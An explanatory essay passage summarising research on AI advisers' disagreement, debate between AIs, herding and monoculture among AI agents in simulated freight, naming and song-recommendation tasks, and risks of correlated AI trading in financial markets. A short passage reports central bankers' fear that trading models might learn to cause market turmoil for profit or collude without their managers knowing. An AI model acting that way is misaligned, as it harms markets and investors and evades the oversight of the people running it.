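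Users may also read too much into disagreement among AI advisers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers would disagree even if nothing were wrong with them. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. If advisers are right less than 80% of the time, a split with at least two dissenters eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. At 70% accuracy, this happens with 14 or more advisers. A narrow split should still lower confidence somewhat. The majority of 14 such advisers is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84% of the time when they divide eight to six.

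These calculations assume independent errors. Sasahara and colleagues point out that advisers that make similar mistakes can be unanimously wrong far more often, and that the user cannot tell when this has happened. Suppose each adviser is right 80% of the time, but on one question in ten they all give the same wrong answer. On the other questions their errors are unrelated, and each is right 89% of the time. If three advisers agree, they are right 86% of the time, compared with 98% if all their errors had been unrelated. If 20 advisers agree, they are right only 46% of the time, because 20 imperfect advisers are rarely all right even on the other questions, so unanimous agreement more often comes from a shared error.

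Users may gain more from two AI advisers that argue opposite sides than from one adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two AIs that each defended one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for the true statement in half of the sessions and the false one in the other half, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before the advice and 48.8% after).

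The gain from debate may be partly luck, because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing and the two groups' final scores were only nine points apart. Carro and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters, so any benefit came from hearing the opposing case and not from a difference between models. A user can therefore try the method with one assistant by asking it to argue each side. Debate works only if the true answer is among the options. It also can't reveal facts that neither side knows, so a debate about the price of a house won't reveal that the basement floods if neither side knows it does.

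## AI agents that buy and trade for their users

People who ask an assistant for advice can still compare its answer with what they know. An AI agent, an assistant that can also take actions, may choose and pay without giving them that chance. In the previous section's house example, buyers adopted the assistant's estimate and then made personal adjustments. When agents make the offers, those adjustments are lost unless buyers include them in their instructions. If a buyer noticed a damp basement but never told the agent, the offer won't reflect it.

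In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden said that shoppers had until then mainly used agents for recommendations and completed purchases themselves. Technology companies were working to automate that last step. Because large-scale buying by agents is so new, most evidence on how they behave as a group comes from simulations.

### A simulated freight market

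Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a market in which AI agents choose who carries their companies' goods. Fifty shippers each had one load to send every day for thirty days, and twenty carriers competed for the work. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made the shippers' choices, while the carriers followed fixed rules. Each day had four steps:

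1. Each shipper's agent read a list of carriers, with their prices, customer ratings, size and specialty, and named three in order of preference.
2. The load went to the first of the three that still had room. If all three were full, nobody carried it and the shipper bore a delay cost.
3. Carriers that had attracted more demand than they could serve raised their prices, and the others lowered theirs. The change was 10% of the gap between demand and capacity, so a carrier offered ten times what it could carry raised its price by 90%, up to a fixed maximum.
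4. Shippers reviewed their completed deliveries, which updated the carriers' ratings.

The agents could not see each other's choices, and on the first day they had no history to learn from. Even so, when all fifty used OpenAI's model, between 14 and 37 of them put the same carrier first, depending on the run. That carrier was also the most common first choice when Ezaki and colleagues gave the same set of carriers to the other two companies' models. In the run they describe in most detail, the top choice was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, which made it sensible for any one shipper. But no carrier could take more than 70 tons a day, and 37 average loads weigh about 590 tons.

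The agents' first choices then became somewhat less concentrated. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day and 42% of recent first choices by the end of the month, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. In one run, the original favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum. This shift cost shippers money, as the average price rose by about 80% over the month and their surplus halved.

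To test whether prices or capacity limits had dispersed the agents, Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly. The favourite carrier lost its lead more slowly but ended the month with about the same share. They conclude that capacity limits dispersed the agents and prices determined how quickly. But the test doesn't fully separate the two effects. Even at the slowest setting, a carrier offered ten times its capacity raised its price by 18% in a day, so prices still had plenty of time to disperse the agents over thirty days.

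Final concentration was about the same whether agents saw live ratings, ratings that never changed or each carrier's true reliability. New carriers without ratings still got work because the established ones were full or expensive. One reliable newcomer began with a rating of 0.25 from four early reviews, carried 81 loads and finished at 0.84, close to its true reliability of 0.90. But reliability had no effect on deliveries in this simulation, so an agent was no worse off for ignoring it. Better ratings might matter more in a market where unreliable carriers lose goods.

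What the platform displayed had a larger effect. With OpenAI's model, the top three carriers' final share was 26–31% when each agent saw a random selection of up to ten carriers, and about 43% when it saw all twenty, because longer lists let every agent find the same favourite. With Anthropic's model, the share never exceeded 31%, however long the list. Mixing the three companies' models lowered the final share only from 46% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity that day lowered it to 29% and doubled the shippers' surplus, because the agents never crowded onto one carrier.

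All fifty agents had the same prompt, except that each had one of five priorities, such as low cost or reliability. Real companies would write their own instructions and have their own contracts, so Ezaki and colleagues consider the first-day agreement an upper limit.

### Agents that try to avoid each other

The freight agents would have done better if each had avoided the carrier that the others were likely to choose, but nobody told them to try. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models can do this when asked. They gave 16 language models and 301 people requests such as "name a city" or "name a colour". Some only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match an unseen partner's answer or differ from it. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the instructions told the models that they would receive a reward for succeeding. The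 table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of the same model agreed half as often when they had a reason to differ, but still about seven times as often as people did. Their written reasoning often included the need to pick something obscure, but two copies of a model can easily pick the same obscure city. If a model used no randomness and both copies had identical instructions, they would match every time.

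When they were supposed to differ, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, while two copies of one of Google's small Gemma models matched 93% of the time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, were better at differing. Settings that made answers more random also helped, as did telling a model to list many answers and pick one at random, but people still differed more successfully than the models.

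Pairing different models cut agreement on a city from 27% to 9%, but mixing models in the freight market had little effect. This is probably because no city is a better answer than any other, so the choice depends on each model's quirks. In the freight market, every model tended to favour the same carrier because of its price and ratings. Using a different company's model may therefore do least to prevent crowding when one option looks clearly best.

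### Agents that copy each other

Agents can also make the same choices because they see what others have chosen. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 models in place of people. In the original, listeners in separate groups could see which songs were popular. Each model played 12,960 agents with different backgrounds and musical tastes. An agent saw the titles of 48 new AI-generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. As in the original, some agents saw no counts, some saw titles in random order with the number of earlier recommendations beside them, and others saw the most recommended songs first.

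Seeing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from what the same model recommended without them. To measure the shift, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(i) log[p(i)/q(i)],

where p(i) is song i's share of recommendations with counts visible and q(i) its share without them. On average, the divergence was about nine times the human figure with titles in random order and four times with the most popular first. These ratios make the difference sound larger than it is, because the measure grows roughly with the square of the shift. If two songs would normally split recommendations evenly, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.020 and an 80–20 split gives 0.193. The divergence is almost ten times as large, but the shift in shares is only three times as large.

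Reasoning models herded less than models without reasoning, which diverged 2.4 times as far when songs were in random order and 3.2 times as far when popular songs came first. GPT-5 came close to the human figure when popular songs came first, and results for three reasoning models varied slightly less between worlds than results for people. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability also tended to herd less, which is some reason to expect less herding from today's stronger models.

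People's early mistakes faded more reliably than the models' did. In 15 of the 16 original human worlds, the songs' popularity matched their appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. In the models' worlds, the match improved in some and worsened in others, and when the popular songs were listed first, the average change was close to zero. The models' mistakes might still have faded in a longer experiment.

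The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to songs by real bands and decided whether to download them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the models all had the same task. Each world contained copies of only one model, so the experiment did not test whether a mix of models would herd as much.

### How similar models could cause a sell-off

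Crowding in financial markets can cause much larger losses than a late delivery. Suppose 100 investment funds use similar models, which all pick the same bond. Each fund buys $50 million of it, using $10 million of its own money and $40 million from a lender that will finance at most 80% of the holding. A sell-off could then develop as follows:

1. Bad news lowers the price by 2%. Each fund loses $1 million, which leaves it with $9 million of its own.
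2. At the lender's limit, $9 million supports a holding of $45 million. The fund has bonds worth $49 million, so it must sell $4 million.
3. One such sale would hardly affect the price, but all 100 funds together sell $400 million. Suppose that this pushes the price down by another 2%.
4. The new loss forces another round of sales, and so on. If nobody else steps in to buy and later sales have a proportional effect, the price ends up about 10% below where it started, and each fund has lost about 40% of its own money.

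If equal numbers of funds had bought each of ten similar bonds, only ten funds would own the one with bad news. Their first round of sales would be $40 million, and the price would fall by about 2.2% in total. The larger loss could occur even if the models were right about the bond. Each fund made a reasonable purchase and then a necessary sale, but none took account of the others. If the models had also underestimated the bond's risk, that shared error would have made the harm worse.

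### What central banks have seen and what they fear

People caused sell-offs like this long before AI, and central banks have so far seen little sign that AI has changed them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reported that firms mostly used or planned to use AI for tasks such as improving internal processes and detecting fraud. High-speed traders already used older techniques such as decision trees to refine their strategies, but autonomous AI trading models did "not yet appear to be in widespread production".

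The Bank of England warned that if many firms relied on a few models or data sets, they might in future take similar positions and sell together under stress. It said models might also learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, or collude without their managers knowing. It saw possible benefits too, since better risk management could leave fewer firms exposed to forced selling, and investments tailored to each customer could make holdings less alike.

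A year later, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) still found little evidence of advanced AI in core trading and investment, partly because firms thought it too unpredictable. The committee expected the risks to grow as more firms planned to use advanced AI. In June, Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

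In the same month, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, warned in *Project Logos* (2026) that shared AI infrastructure "could lead to greater homogeneity in decision-making". *Project Logos* announces a simulation in which language models will manage investment portfolios. It gives the reason for the research and contains no results.

The Bank of England's committee returned to the subject in November and examined how markets might behave if many agents responded to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). That month Jonathan Hall, a committee member, also warned that trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

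### Evidence from simulated and real investors

Some simulations suggest that language models may be less prone to panic than other kinds of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulates investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Withdrawals can force a fund to sell assets cheaply, which hurts those who stay, so each investor has a reason to leave if others are leaving. Investors that used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, coordinated well but withdrew too readily when the fund's assets might default. Language models held more varied beliefs, which made their behaviour harder to predict. The study compares two types of AI, so it doesn't show whether either would panic less than people.

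The best evidence from a real market concerns advice from ChatGPT. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined how trading changed when private investors lost access to ChatGPT during 21 unexpected outages in US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days.

| Measure | Change during outages |
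|---|---|
| Number of trades by private investors | −6.3% |
| Volatility specific to single companies | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared across an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared across the market | −27.5% |

Stocks also moved together less during outages. The strongest common pattern in their prices explained 11.4% of the variation, compared with 17.0% at other times. Trading costs fell slightly, and measures of disagreement among investors rose. He concludes that ChatGPT makes private investors' beliefs more alike, so their errors no longer cancel out.

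One reason for caution is that the gap between private investors' buying and selling, the most direct sign of a herd, did not change significantly. Investors with access to ChatGPT also overreacted when selling, according to He, but the differences were only weakly significant. A 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility is surprisingly large for a 6% fall in private investors' trades. With only 21 outages, a few that coincided with calm days could account for much of it, although the effect on trading remained when He left out days with major economic news. The data also don't include the investors' questions or ChatGPT's answers. However, if people switched to another assistant during an outage, the measured effect would be too small.

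These investors placed their own orders, so they could still reject the advice. Ballestero and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cao and others, which found that access to generative AI increased similarity in cryptocurrency markets. There is still no direct evidence on large numbers of autonomous AI traders in real markets.

### When a crowd breaks up

In the freight market, when agents crowded onto a favourite carrier, it immediately filled up and became more expensive, which gave the next agent a reason to go elsewhere. In the song experiment, a popular song was as easy to recommend as any other, so agents had no such reason to switch. Financial markets can make crowding worse. When many funds buy a bond, its price rises and the early buyers make a profit, which a model may treat as evidence that the bond was a good choice. If the price then falls, funds that borrowed money to buy the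 bond are forced to sell.

Different instructions can also lead agents to make different choices. By the last week of one freight run, agents told to minimise cost were paying about a third as much as those told to put reliability first, and the two groups mostly used different carriers. In Ballestero and colleagues' games, assigning models different personal characteristics also made their answers less alike. An agent that knows its user's circumstances has more reason to choose differently from other agents. But this helps only while the agents are free to follow their instructions. Funds with different goals that own the same bond and have borrowed on the same terms will still have to sell it at the same time.

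The timing of feedback matters because agents can correct only decisions they haven't made yet. A freight agent chose again every day, and a bad choice delayed one load. Mortgage investors in the 2000s could wait two years to learn how many borrowers would default, and lenders kept making similar loans in the meantime. In a sell-off, a fund may learn how crowded its position is only after it has lost money.

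Showing carriers' remaining capacity worked well in the freight simulation because agents learned about the crowding before they chose. The equivalent in finance would be to publish how much of an asset investors hold as a group. The Bank of England said in 2025 that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, was consulting on better disclosure of this kind. Breeden also raised the possibility of halting trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a crash. A halt would give people time to step in, but funds that had borrowed too much would still need to sell when trading resumed.
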